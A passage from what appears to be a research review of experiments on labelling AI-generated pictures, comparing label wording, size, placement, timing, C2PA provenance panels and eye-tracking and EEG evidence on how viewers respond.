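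People relied on labels despite distrusting them. In the group where every AI picture had a label, 67% still said they had noticed AI pictures without one. By the reasoning above, a missing label should do little to reassure someone who suspects that coverage is poor. Either it reassured these participants more than it should have, or something else made them believe the falsely captioned photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the labels may have drawn attention to the new danger of AI and away from the old danger of photographs shown out of context.

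The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true, and some of the resulting posts may have seemed odd. The four combinations of true or false claims with AI or human-made pictures were equally common, which would not happen in a real feed. Altay and Gilardi also mixed labelled and unlabelled items but found no spillover for headlines, so text may again behave differently from pictures. But the German and American-European results fit together well. In both experiments, only the unlabelled human-made pictures clearly gained. The gain was an improvement in the German experiment and an error in the American-European one, because only the latter attached false claims to real photographs.

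### Marking human-made pictures too

Because "TRUE" stamps removed the side effect for headlines, Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "Human-made" or "Verified" label alongside the AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also recommend certifying authentic content. They say people are already more inclined to doubt true news than to believe false news, so platforms should help them recognise what is reliable. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when C2PA metadata confirms it.

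The idea depends on the unmarked items having the same mixture as the original set. The headline experiment met this condition by design, because fact-checkers had marked three quarters of the false headlines and three quarters of the true ones. AI labels and camera marks may not meet it, because they come from different systems with different coverage. In the earlier example, the feed has 70 photographs and 30 AI pictures, and the platform labels 30% of the AI pictures. The table shows the chance that a picture with neither an AI label nor a camera mark is a photograph.

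| Share of photographs marked as human-made | Photographs left unmarked | AI pictures left unmarked | Chance that an unmarked picture is a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 21 | 77% |
| 5% | 66.5 | 21 | 76% |
| 30% | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 28 | 21 | 57% |

A mark on 5% of photographs changes almost nothing. At 30%, equal to the coverage of the AI labels, the implied authenticity effect disappears. Above 30%, viewers start to doubt ordinary photographs without a mark, so the improvement harms the people who own them. Similarly, the third group in the headline experiment became less willing to share true stories that had no stamp.

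A human-made mark also certifies less than a "TRUE" stamp. Snopes had checked the claims in the headlines, while a camera signature shows only how a file was created. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, false claims beside human-made pictures gained credibility from the absence of an AI label. A "Human-made" badge on the same posts would probably make those claims even more credible. It would also make unlabelled fakes less credible, and which effect matters more depends on how many falsely captioned photographs and unlabelled fakes a feed contains.

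Experiments suggest that labelling work as human-made would affect how much people like it more reliably than whether they believe it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 participants rated identical paintings higher for beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were presented as "human-created" than as "AI-generated". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content, so a human-made label might increase trust there. Such a label seems to do little to make arguments more convincing, judging by the human-expert label that Gallegos and colleagues tested.

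Neither picture experiment included a human-made mark, so its effect on belief in unlabelled fakes is still a prediction from the headline study. The effect would also depend on who attaches the mark. People in the focus groups trusted uploaders' own declarations least of the labelling methods they discussed, and someone posting a fake would have more reason to tick a "human-made" box than a passenger who had really photographed the flooded station. If she used an old phone that didn't sign its photos, her picture would have no mark of either kind, just like an AI picture the platform had missed.

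## Experiments on size and placement

A platform that labels the flooded-station picture has to choose the label's size and position. Most of the experiments described so far kept these fixed and either varied the wording or compared a label with no label. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared whole label designs.

### Ten designs on eight pictures

The researchers first collected labels that platforms and news organisations were already using and sorted their features into four dimensions:

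- Sentiment: alarming words such as "Deepfake", neutral words that don't mention AI, or neutral words that do ("Made with AI").
- Icon and colour: a red warning sign, a neutral icon such as the diamond shapes many AI tools use, or no icon.
- Position: on the picture and hiding part of it (as the BBC and CNN do), above the picture (Instagram), or on the picture without hiding anything important (TikTok).
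- Detail: a short phrase, or a fuller account of how someone made the picture.

These options allow 54 combinations, of which the researchers tested ten. In August 2024 they recruited participants through Prolific and kept 911 who finished the survey and passed an attention check. Each person saw eight pictures framed like Facebook or Instagram posts. Four were fakes, such as Angela Merkel dancing with Vladimir Putin, and four were genuine photographs, such as the same two leaders shaking hands. A control group of about 80 people saw no labels. Each of the other ten groups saw one label design on all eight pictures, including the genuine ones.

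For each picture, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to believe that AI had created or significantly altered it.

| Design | Average rating | Gain over no label |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.90 | |
| Red "Deepfake" warning, hiding part of the picture | 3.22 | 0.23 SD |
| Content Credentials panel with details | 3.26 | 0.27 SD |
| "Made with AI" with a diamond icon, at the top | 3.46 | 0.42 SD |
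| "Made with AI", bottom right | 3.50 | 0.45 SD |
| The other six designs | 3.21 to 3.36 | 0.23 to 0.35 SD |

Every label design raised viewers' belief that AI had made the pictures. The most effective design moved a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 67th.

The choice among the ten designs explained only about 0.6% of the variance in individual ratings, even though the best design raised the average rating by 0.60 points, twice as much as the weakest (0.30). The percentage is small because ratings also differed greatly from person to person and between content as different as a dancing Merkel and a celebrity selfie. For a platform with a billion users, the difference in averages matters more than the 0.6%.

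The gap between the best and worst designs may be partly due to chance, though. The analysis treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people. Someone who generally distrusts pictures or labels will tend to give eight similar ratings, so the 7,000 or so ratings contain less information than the same number from separate people would. If the correlation between one person's ratings is about 0.2, which is modest for this kind of question, the differences among the ten designs are no longer statistically significant. The gain from having any label remains significant after that correction, even for the weakest design. The researchers plan to reanalyse the data with a method that accounts for repeated ratings.

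The researchers had also chosen their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. With about 80 people in each group and the same correlation of 0.2, the experiment could reliably detect gaps of roughly 0.24 SD or more between two designs. The largest observed gap was 0.22 SD.

### What the ten designs can't separate

The comparison between the two "Made with AI" labels comes closest to testing placement. The labels had the same wording, but one sat at the top and the other at the bottom right. Their scores differed by 0.04 points, though after allowing for repeated ratings, a true difference of about 0.2 points in either direction would still fit the data. The top label also had an icon, so the effects of icon and placement could have offset each other.

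The label that hid part of the picture did poorly, but this doesn't show that covering the content is ineffective, because that label also read "Deepfake" instead of "Made with AI". Epstein's survey had found that people apply "deepfake" to misleading content regardless of how it was made. Gamage's participants complained about the wording, and one objected that the label mentioned a deepfake but not AI. The rating question was about AI, so a label that didn't mention AI was at a disadvantage wherever it was placed.

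Size was not one of the study's four dimensions, so the researchers can't isolate its effect. Some labels were larger than others because a panel of details needs more space than three words. Several participants wanted the labels smaller or moved to a corner, and one thought a label "should not be that big and cover a big part photo". Others asked for bolder colours or a watermark that nobody could crop out. These preferences about how a feed should look don't show which label people would notice in everyday use.

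The attention check makes the problem worse. It tested whether participants had noted the label's content, and the researchers dropped those who answered wrongly. But size and position should mainly affect whether people notice a label. An experiment that removes inattentive viewers and gives the rest a 20-minute paid survey will underestimate how much a more prominent label could affect people who scroll past.

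Another difficulty is that half of the labelled pictures were genuine photographs, which carried a false label. The published ratings average fakes and photographs together, so an average of 3.50 could mean that viewers gave the fakes 4.5 and the photographs 2.5, having seen through the false labels, or that they gave both 3.5 because the label had removed the difference. One participant wrote that the label "made me consider that the photos I thought maybe weren't AI actually were AI". Another had seen some of the pictures before and knew that not all of them were fake. The survey asked people to judge each picture "fake" or "real", and those answers could show which happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

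A high score in this experiment means that a label persuaded people AI was involved, whether or not it was. The paper has no result for perceived authenticity because it has none from the fake-or-real question, the only one that could show whether people thought Merkel and Putin had really danced.

The labels didn't detectably change engagement either. Average willingness to like a post was about 1.7 out of 5 with or without a label, and the averages for commenting and sharing also barely moved. Willingness to like or comment was already low, so it had little room to fall. The red "Deepfake" label may be an exception, because it lowered the liking score from 1.67 to 1.51, but that was one of 30 comparisons and looks doubtful once the repeated ratings are taken into account. Participants who saw labels mildly agreed that the label had made them think before engaging, but their answers about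 liking, commenting and sharing suggest that this thinking had little effect.

Viewers trusted the detailed Content Credentials panel most, although it ranked sixth of the ten at conveying its message. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* has since put a label in the bottom-right position, citing Gamage and colleagues as the reason. Reusing the position is sensible because it makes results easier to compare, but a placement based on one confounded result could become standard before anyone has tested it.

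### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the area or text height of an AI label while keeping the words, position and picture the same, so there is no direct evidence on whether India's 10% or China's 5% works better than half or twice as much. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied something related to size, such as how long a label stays up, whether its type is bold, or whether it blocks the screen.

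Many countries fix the share of a cigarette pack that a health warning must cover, but even excellent evidence that larger pack warnings reduce smoking would be little help to a regulator deciding whether an AI label should cover a tenth of a picture. A smoker handles the same pack many times a day, while someone scrolling through a feed sees a picture once, perhaps for a second. The pack warning describes a danger that applies to every cigarette, but "AI-generated" leaves open whether the picture misleads. A larger AI label also covers more of what the viewer is trying to judge, whereas a larger pack warning takes space only from the brand's logo.

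Advertising is a closer comparison, since a disclosure there also competes with the content for attention. *Invisible transparency* tracked the eyes of 120 people as they looked at Facebook political advertisements with one of three versions of the notice saying who paid. It measured whether they looked at the notice, remembered it and could name the sponsor. A larger label should help with all three, but they don't show whether people believed the advertisement.

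*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small student project, came closer to varying the type itself. It showed 52 people short passages of advice about money, health or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a plain one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for plain type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant. But passages with no disclaimer scored 3.12. Since those passages had no notice to influence anyone, most of the score must reflect a habit of answering near the middle of the scale. The study therefore provides very little evidence for or against an effect of bold type.

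The largest labels are warnings that interrupt the viewer by filling the whole screen for a few seconds. In the hit-and-run experiments by Spearing and colleagues, such a warning had a larger effect than the small banners in other studies, though it also said that the content was likely to be false, which most AI labels don't. Some of Gamage's participants suggested a similar approach for feeds, blurring or greying out the picture until the viewer taps on the warning. In Pennycook and colleagues' second headline experiment, more salient warnings came with larger effects on the marked headlines and larger side effects on the unmarked ones. These results suggest that prominence matters, but each comparison also changes the wording, the task or the outcome, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a 10% band.

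### Three seconds or the whole advertisement

Duration has had a somewhat cleaner test. MediaScience, the advertising research firm whose study had found that labels don't hurt a good advertisement, showed video advertisements to 900 Americans in five groups and checked how many realised that AI had made them. Marketing Dive reports the results:

| Label | Viewers who realised AI made the advertisement |
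|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Icon throughout | 38% |
| Text in seconds 4 to 6 | 40% |
| Text in the first 3 seconds | 46% |
| Text throughout | 49% |

TV Tech printed the same numbers as scores for "ad memory". This was apparently a mistake, because the 28% and 36% increases it gives for awareness match rises from 36 to 46 and from 36 to 49.

Without a label, 36% of viewers recognised the advertisement as AI-made, so a label could inform only the other 64%. Text shown throughout raised recognition by 13 percentage points, which is about one in five of the viewers who would otherwise have missed it. Text in the first three seconds raised it by 10 points, text in seconds four to six by 4, and the icon by 2. Even with text on screen throughout, about half of viewers didn't realise the advertisement was AI-made.

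The two short labels both lasted three seconds and differed only in timing, and the early one did better by six points. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, and a gap between two groups would have to reach about ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The advantage of early text over late text is therefore plausible but unproven, as is the three-point advantage of continuous text over text shown only in the opening seconds. Only the gap between continuous text and no label is clearly larger than chance would explain.

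This bears on the choice between China's two-second opening notice and India's April proposal for a continuous one. For people who watch from the start, a label seems to have most of its effect in the opening seconds. The case for continuous text is stronger for people who join halfway through or see only an excerpt, and an experiment that plays each advertisement from the beginning doesn't include them.

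The icon's poor result is more worrying for Europe, where the European Commission has released free icons for labelling AI content, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. The icons should be visible when a person first sees the item, and nothing should cover them. In the Commission's own user tests, the icon worked better with a text label beside it. Similarly, Gamage found that "Made with AI" did as well without a diamond as with one. The effect seems to come from the words, at least until people learn what a new symbol means. Varan thought that teaching people what the icon means would probably help.

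MediaScience ran the study with MediaPet, an AI video company that gains if advertisers stop fearing labels. That interest is more reason to doubt the findings about brand attitude and liking than the awareness scores, which don't make labels look good. The bigger limitation is that awareness corresponds only to the belief that AI made the item, the first row of the table of outcomes for the flooded station. The reports don't describe any test of whether viewers believed the advertisement's claims.

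### Before the post or after it

A label can also appear too late to shape the first impression. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) tested this in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, using two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. Participants looked at Instagram profiles whose pictures the researchers had labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The researchers measured emotional engagement (how people felt about the content) and behavioural engagement (whether they would like or share it).

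Labels mentioning AI reduced both kinds of engagement, especially for posts meant to stir feelings. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, gives the approximate drops in emotional engagement relative to the human-created label:

| Content | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
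| Rational, such as facts about a product | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

The researchers then used emotional posts to compare an early label with one that people saw only after the content. The late label shrank the loss for AI-enhanced posts by about 13 points, roughly half, but made no difference for AI-generated posts. Wessel's explanation is that people who enjoy a post and then learn that AI polished it can still credit the human behind it, while people who learn afterwards that no human made it may feel deceived.

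This gives creators and platforms a reason to put the label where viewers see it late or never. Meta's practice of moving notices about AI-modified posts into the options menu has that effect, whatever the company's reasons. Wessel told Sørensen that many labels are designed to be easy to overlook, which lets platforms comply with the rules even though viewers are unlikely to notice the labels. He offered no internal evidence of intent, but a company that earns money from engagement has a motive to make labels small. A size requirement would work against that motive. The EU's rule that disclosure must come by the first exposure similarly works against late labels.

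Engagement is a poor guide to belief, however. Someone who learns that a machine painted a sunset may stop caring about it and still think that such sunsets happen there. Conversely, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in Wittenberg's experiments without detectably changing people's intention to share. In the British experiment by Wang and colleagues, perceived accuracy fell even though the notice came at the end of the article, after people had read it. This is one hint that late labels can lower belief, but nobody in that study saw the notice first, so it can't show whether an early one would have done more.

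In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) also vary whether the label appears before, during or after an advertisement. They record eye movements and facial expressions, so their work will help explain how timing affects attention and feeling, but not how it affects belief.

### How many people a test of size would need

The experiment may be missing partly because it would need many participants. A small label has only a modest effect on belief, and making it bigger presumably adds even less.

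Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in misleading posts by 0.14 SD. If 60% of viewers noticed the label and the rest were unaffected, a larger label that 75% noticed would reach a quarter more people and lower belief by 0.175 SD, a gain of 0.035 SD.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the convention of accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a difference that really exists. With d = 0.035, the top of the fraction is 15.68 and the bottom is 0.001225, which gives 12,800 people per group if each person rates one post. The table repeats the calculation for labels that are harder to miss.

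| Viewers who notice the larger label | Its effect on belief | Gain over the small label | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.175 SD | 0.035 SD | 12,800 |
| 90% | 0.210 SD | 0.070 SD | 3,200 |
| 100% | 0.233 SD | 0.093 SD | 1,800 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Wittenberg's October experiment had about 645 people in each group, so it could not have reliably detected the benefit of a label that nobody missed, let alone that of a somewhat larger one. The calculation assumes the 60% figure and that size works only by getting more people to notice the label. If viewers also see a very large label as a stronger warning, the gain would be bigger and a smaller experiment could detect it.

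Researchers need far fewer participants if each person rates several posts. Suppose everyone rated eight posts, four with the small label and four with the large one. With the same correlation of 0.2 between a person's ratings, about 2,560 people in all could detect the gain of 0.035 SD, a tenth of the 25,600 needed for two groups with one rating each. But people who saw both sizes might reasonably conclude that the platform uses large labels for worse fakes. The experiment would then measure the effect of that inference and overstate the effect of a rule that set one size for every label. Showing each person eight posts with only one label size avoids this problem but requires 3,840 people per group.

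A government could afford even the expensive version of the experiment. At the $12 an hour that Gamage's participants received, 25,600 five-minute surveys would cost about $25,600, plus the recruitment site's fees. A platform could run a better experiment by showing two label sizes to random halves of its users and asking some of them one survey question.

The best label in Gamage's study raised the belief that AI had made the pictures by 0.45 SD, about three times the effect on belief in the claim in Wittenberg's study. If a larger label strengthened both effects by a quarter, about 1,270 people per group would be enough to detect the change in beliefs about origin, but would give only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the change in belief about the claim. Researchers would then probably conclude that larger labels change beliefs about a picture's origin but not belief in its claim,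 even if size had strengthened both effects in the same proportion.

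## Experiments that show people provenance information

A bigger label gets more people to see the same few words. Provenance metadata can hold much more than a label, but most viewers see only a small sign that it exists and have to click to read it.

### What appears on the screen

If the flooded-station picture reaches LinkedIn with its Content Credentials intact, the app puts a small "Cr" icon on it. Clicking the icon opens a panel that usually names whoever signed the record (here OpenAI), gives a date and lists any edits. If someone combined several pictures, the panel may show the originals. Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues write in *Media Provenance*, a paper from the BBC and a Norwegian media network, that C2PA's guidance recommends four levels of detail, from a sign that information is available, through a short summary, to long technical descriptions.

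*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) shows one AI-generated picture with credentials on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the uploader switched on the platform's own AI label, and viewers had to select that label to open a panel with more information.

### A Twitter-like feed with credentials

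Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, ran an early test with 298 Americans and 297 Britons. Participants rated nine posts on an imitation of Twitter, then rated the same posts again with an icon on each that opened a provenance panel. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with a claim about each post's picture or video and how much they trusted that picture or video to give reliable information.

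Five posts were honest and four were deceptive. Two of the deceptive posts were composites, which combine parts of several pictures, and the other two were genuine recordings with false claims. One genuine photograph from the set seemed to show a meteor falling into a volcano, but the meteor had probably landed about 10 kilometres away. The researchers based the panels on histories that the fact-checking site Snopes had uncovered, and invented plausible signers.

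About half the participants saw normal credentials on every post. The rest saw incomplete credentials on two posts and invalid ones on two others. Credentials become incomplete when someone edits a file with software that doesn't update the record, and invalid when someone tampers with the record. Participants saw a guide to the icon and panel, but it didn't explain incomplete or invalid credentials. The table gives the average change from the first rating to the second.

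| Credentials | Honest posts: belief in claim | Honest posts: trust | Deceptive posts: belief in claim | Deceptive posts: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on every post | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Normal, beside faulty ones | +0.20 | +0.19 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.53 | −0.86 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −1.14 | −0.57 | −0.68 |

Credentials reduced belief in the false claims most for the two composites, by 0.92 and 0.82 points. A panel that shows the original pictures gives viewers evidence that a two-word label can't. But a real forger would have little reason to sign a record of the splicing. And because nobody rated the posts twice without credentials, some of the change may come from seeing the posts a second time.

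The test of faulty credentials is stronger because other participants saw the same posts with normal credentials. Incomplete credentials lowered belief in one true news story by 0.43 points, and invalid credentials lowered belief in another by 1.16 points. The second drop was larger than the one the panels produced for either composite.

Feng and colleagues think participants confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. Tampering may justify some suspicion, but a gap in the record may only mean that a newspaper's picture editor used old software. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source", and another thought the name Adobe meant that someone had manipulated the image. Yet participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5.

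Normal credentials could also mislead. Among the lifestyle posts that weren't composites, one honest and one deceptive, they raised belief in the claims by 0.21 points on average, but participants got no closer to the right answers, which implies that the false claim gained belief too. Similarly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI labels appeared in a feed, false claims beside human-made pictures became more believable. The same posts with normal credentials also scored slightly higher when other posts had faulty credentials, by 0.08 points on trust and 0.09 on belief, which resembles the implied authenticity effect.

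The researchers also tested three versions of the icon: alone, with a phrase such as "Content Credentials", and with that phrase plus a line naming the signer or the fault. They detected no difference in belief, trust or understanding between the versions. Because the guide had shown everyone where to look, the researchers couldn't tell whether more words would attract the attention of people who were scrolling. A couple of participants said they would have missed the icon without the guide.

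C2PA funded the study, and two of its five authors worked for Adobe, which helped found C2PA. Both organizations had reason to hope credentials would work, which makes the unfavorable results more convincing.

### Longer labels and more detailed displays

A platform could also put more of the information on the label itself, so that nobody has to click. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 105 students at Cornell University in late 2024. Each student saw six AI-generated pictures, two with each of three labels. The basic label read "AI-generated". The moderate label also described the picture and named the AI model, and the maximum label added a warning that the picture might not accurately represent real events.

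On five-point scales, students rated the more detailed "maximum" label above the basic one for clarity (by 0.70 points), informativeness (1.15) and trustworthiness (0.55). The extra detail had no detectable effect on how believable they found the pictures, or on whether they would like, share or comment on them. The subject of the picture mattered more. Students found pictures of protests, police and robot troops 0.45 points less believable than pictures of landscapes, animals and portraits.

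Based on the published variance, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps in believability of about 0.27 SD or more between two labels, so it could have missed an effect as large as many in the wording studies. It also included no unlabelled AI pictures, so it can't show whether any of the labels changed belief. But the students thought the labels had improved markedly, with no detectable change in belief, which suggests that satisfaction with a label is a poor measure of its effect.

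Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs. The Content Credentials design earned the highest trust, 3.44 out of 5, against 3.00 to 3.35 for the others, although it was less convincing than "Made with AI". Only 62 of the 1,000 responses came from this group, compared with 81 to 98 from each of the others. More people in the Content Credentials group may have failed the attention check. If so, the 3.44 comes from only the most attentive people. Half of the labels were false, so accuracy can't explain why people trusted them.

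The way provenance information is displayed can change what people take from it. In a laboratory study with 32 people, Kusters and colleagues presented the human and AI contributions to news articles as plain text, two kinds of timeline or a chatbot. Plain text communicated the collaboration least well, and the chatbot gave the most depth. The timeline organised by role made AI's part seem larger in articles made mostly by people, while the one organised by task made the human part seem larger in articles made mostly by AI.

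### What news organisations found

News organisations hope to use credentials to show that their own pictures are real, whereas an AI label marks pictures that aren't.

The BBC has studied how people respond to provenance information since 2021. In interviews and a survey of 200 people, 76% preferred a medium amount of information, and the designers chose a drop-down list below the picture. Bevan and colleagues report that the effect on trust was "primarily neutral", with some signs of an increase. Monday and Strappelli (2024), in *Does provenance build trust?*, repeat that result but also report a trial in which 83% of 1,200 people said they trusted the media more after seeing the credentials. Those people chose to take part and answered three multiple-choice questions, so the neutral result is better evidence about the general audience. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted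 by including image provenance* later quoted a BBC researcher saying that trust rose significantly among people who didn't use the BBC, while the effect on its existing users was neutral.

The BBC also ran a live trial with pictures and videos sent in by the public. Its journalists checked the location, the weather and whether earlier copies existed, then added their findings to the signed record, which readers saw in a panel. Ordinary credentials show only a file's history, but the panel also showed why the BBC believed the event had happened. Any increase in trust might therefore have come from the journalists' checks rather than the signature.

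*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues at the University of Bergen, adapts the BBC's design for a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw six news previews, three from a widely trusted outlet such as the BBC and three from a less trusted one such as The Sun. The pictures carried no credentials, a logo, a few details about the source, or a full panel with checks and edits. The table shows the gains over no credentials, measured on scales from 1 to 7.

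| Display | Clarity about the picture's origin | Credibility of the outlet's pictures | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

Every step up in detail helped, although the logo alone did not increase trust in the American outlets. The less trusted outlets gained slightly more than the trusted ones. The BBC's neutral result may be partly due to its smaller sample. If the BBC divided 200 people into two equal groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

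Participants in the Bergen experiment saw the panels already open. Instagram users rarely tap on labels, which suggests that few people would open a panel themselves. Even if 5% of readers opened the full panel and the rest saw only the logo, trust would rise by an average of about 0.15 points (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.13), barely more than the 0.13 points from the logo alone.

The experiment also used only ordinary news pictures, so it can't show whether credentials expose fakes. Readers responded well to the panels even though some of the information was invented. The researchers generated details when an outlet had published too little about a picture, and they filled the field for edits with standard text. A forger could draw a similar panel into a fake, and the cryptographic signature would help only if an app checked it and readers knew where to find the real panel.

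Designers might remove the need to click by reducing the provenance record to a single verdict. Forstner, Lysova and colleagues (2025) compared the standard C2PA label with an "Image Trust Score", and the Bergen group reports that such summary labels could be easier to understand and use. Some participants in the 2023 feed experiment wanted something similar, with green, amber and red icons. Feng's group and the BBC warn against traffic-light colours because people read them as a judgement on the picture.

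### Labels and metadata do different jobs

*Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, groups watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context notes as "attribution measures". The list is useful for a regulator, but it makes metadata look like an alternative to labels, when labels are often based on metadata. Metadata can carry proof of a file's origin from ChatGPT to TikTok, and a label makes that proof visible to viewers.

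*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that some of C2PA's advocates have oversold it. The specifications don't guarantee that changes to every part of a file will be detected, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that even valid credentials can't show whether the event in a picture took place.

A comparison of "labels" with "metadata" usually varies both how the platform identifies AI pictures and how it tells viewers about them. Suppose uploaders declare 30 of every 100 AI pictures and metadata identifies 60. Suppose also that half of viewers notice a visible label and 5% open a panel behind an icon. The table shows how many viewers would learn that AI made the picture they saw if each of the 100 pictures were viewed once. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone who notices a label or opens a panel understands it.

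| How the platform learns of AI use | Visible label | Icon and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader's declaration | 15 | 1.5 |
| Metadata in the file | 30 | 3 |

The best combination is a visible label that the platform adds based on the metadata. Comparing declared labels with metadata behind an icon leaves this option out and gives 15 against 3, which makes labels look five times better. Comparing only coverage also leaves it out, and makes metadata look twice as good, at 60 against 30.

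A fair experiment would test all four combinations and include a group that sees no notices. TikTok could run it, since it already uses both creators' declarations and Content Credentials. The company would randomly assign users to a group, record who noticed the label or opened the panel, and ask whether AI made the picture, whether the event happened and whether the caption was true. The pictures would need to include genuine photographs with false captions and some with incomplete credentials, because credentials misled people about those items in 2023.

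No published experiment appears to have tested provenance information that viewers have to open themselves. Gamage and colleagues compared a credentials design with ordinary labels, but they printed all of them on the pictures.

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested photo credits, a simple form of displayed provenance, as well as AI labels. It showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph, with or without a credit, or a matching AI picture, with or without a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and people were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. Participants who thought AI had made the picture were less interested in the newsletter and thought less of the outlet, by about 10 percentage points on each measure, even when it was a real photograph. The labels did little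 to correct mistaken beliefs about the picture's source.

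## Eye-tracking, brain recordings and label fatigue

Adena and colleagues' participants were poor at remembering where a picture had come from, so a questionnaire afterwards is a weak test of whether people saw a label. Eye-trackers and scalp electrodes record gaze and brain activity while people are still looking. Researchers have used both to study AI labels, mostly with a few dozen participants per study.

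### What the instruments measure

An eye-tracker films a viewer's eyes and calculates where on the screen they are pointing. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). Researchers count the fixations on a label, add up how long they last and note how soon the first one comes. A viewer whose eyes never land near the words "AI-generated" almost certainly hasn't read them, so eye-tracking is good at identifying labels that nobody notices.

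Eye-tracking is much worse at showing how a label affected someone than at showing whether they looked at it. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants and warned against treating gaze as evidence of trust or understanding, because the same gaze pattern can have several causes. Someone who stares at a picture of a flooded station may be fascinated, confused or checking the passengers' hands for extra fingers. In studies with enough other evidence to tell, long looks usually meant difficulty, uncertainty or checking, and seldom liking. People also struggled to identify realistic fakes even after inspecting them closely.

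Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Other brain activity obscures the response to any one picture, so researchers show many pictures and average the recordings from the moment each appears. The average has peaks that researchers have linked to stages of processing. EEG times these peaks very precisely, but researchers rely on earlier experiments to interpret them. The same peak can appear in different situations, and no known peak corresponds to believing what a picture shows.

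In an early study of AI labels, *The nudging effect of AIGC labeling on users' perceptions of automated news*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2023) had 32 people read machine-written news with and without an AI label. The label lowered ratings of trustworthiness and strengthened EEG activity in four frequency bands, which the researchers took to mean closer attention. But they also describe one of those bands, delta, as the main sign of mental fatigue and another, beta, as a sign of concentration, so the recordings are hard to interpret and the ratings are better evidence about trust.

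### Faces with true and false labels

AI labels are normally true, so researchers can't easily separate a reaction to the label from a reaction to the picture. The October 2026 paper *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* avoided this problem by putting "Made with AI" and "Made by a human" labels on both AI-generated and real faces. Thirty people, aged 26 on average, saw 120 AI-generated faces and 120 photographs of real people for four seconds each. Some faces had no label, and the others had one of the two labels in a white box at the bottom right. A third of all the faces had a false label.

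The researchers examined two early peaks. The N2, 200 to 350 milliseconds after the picture appears, tends to be larger when something is unexpected or conspicuous. The P3, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, tends to be larger when people revise their interpretation of what they see. The table gives the differences in microvolts (millionths of a volt).

| Peak | Comparison | Difference in size | 95% interval |
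|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | AI face against real face | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.11 |
| N2 | true label against no label | 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.40 |
| P3 | AI face against real face | −0.04 | −0.12 to 0.04 |
| P3 | false label against no label | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that viewers first register that a label is there, whatever its wording, and then compare it with the face. The face's true origin had no detectable effect on either peak. When a label was false, they say, the response matched the label better than the face's true origin, and they saw no sign that viewers had worked it out. A false label could therefore mislead people who have no way to reject it.

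That would matter a lot for platforms that label automatically, but the evidence is weak. The intervals for both label effects include zero. The statistical model gave each effect about a 96% chance of being in the direction described, which corresponds roughly to p = 0.09 in a conventional test. The white box itself might also have caused the larger N2, since the experiment included no faces with an empty box or an irrelevant caption.

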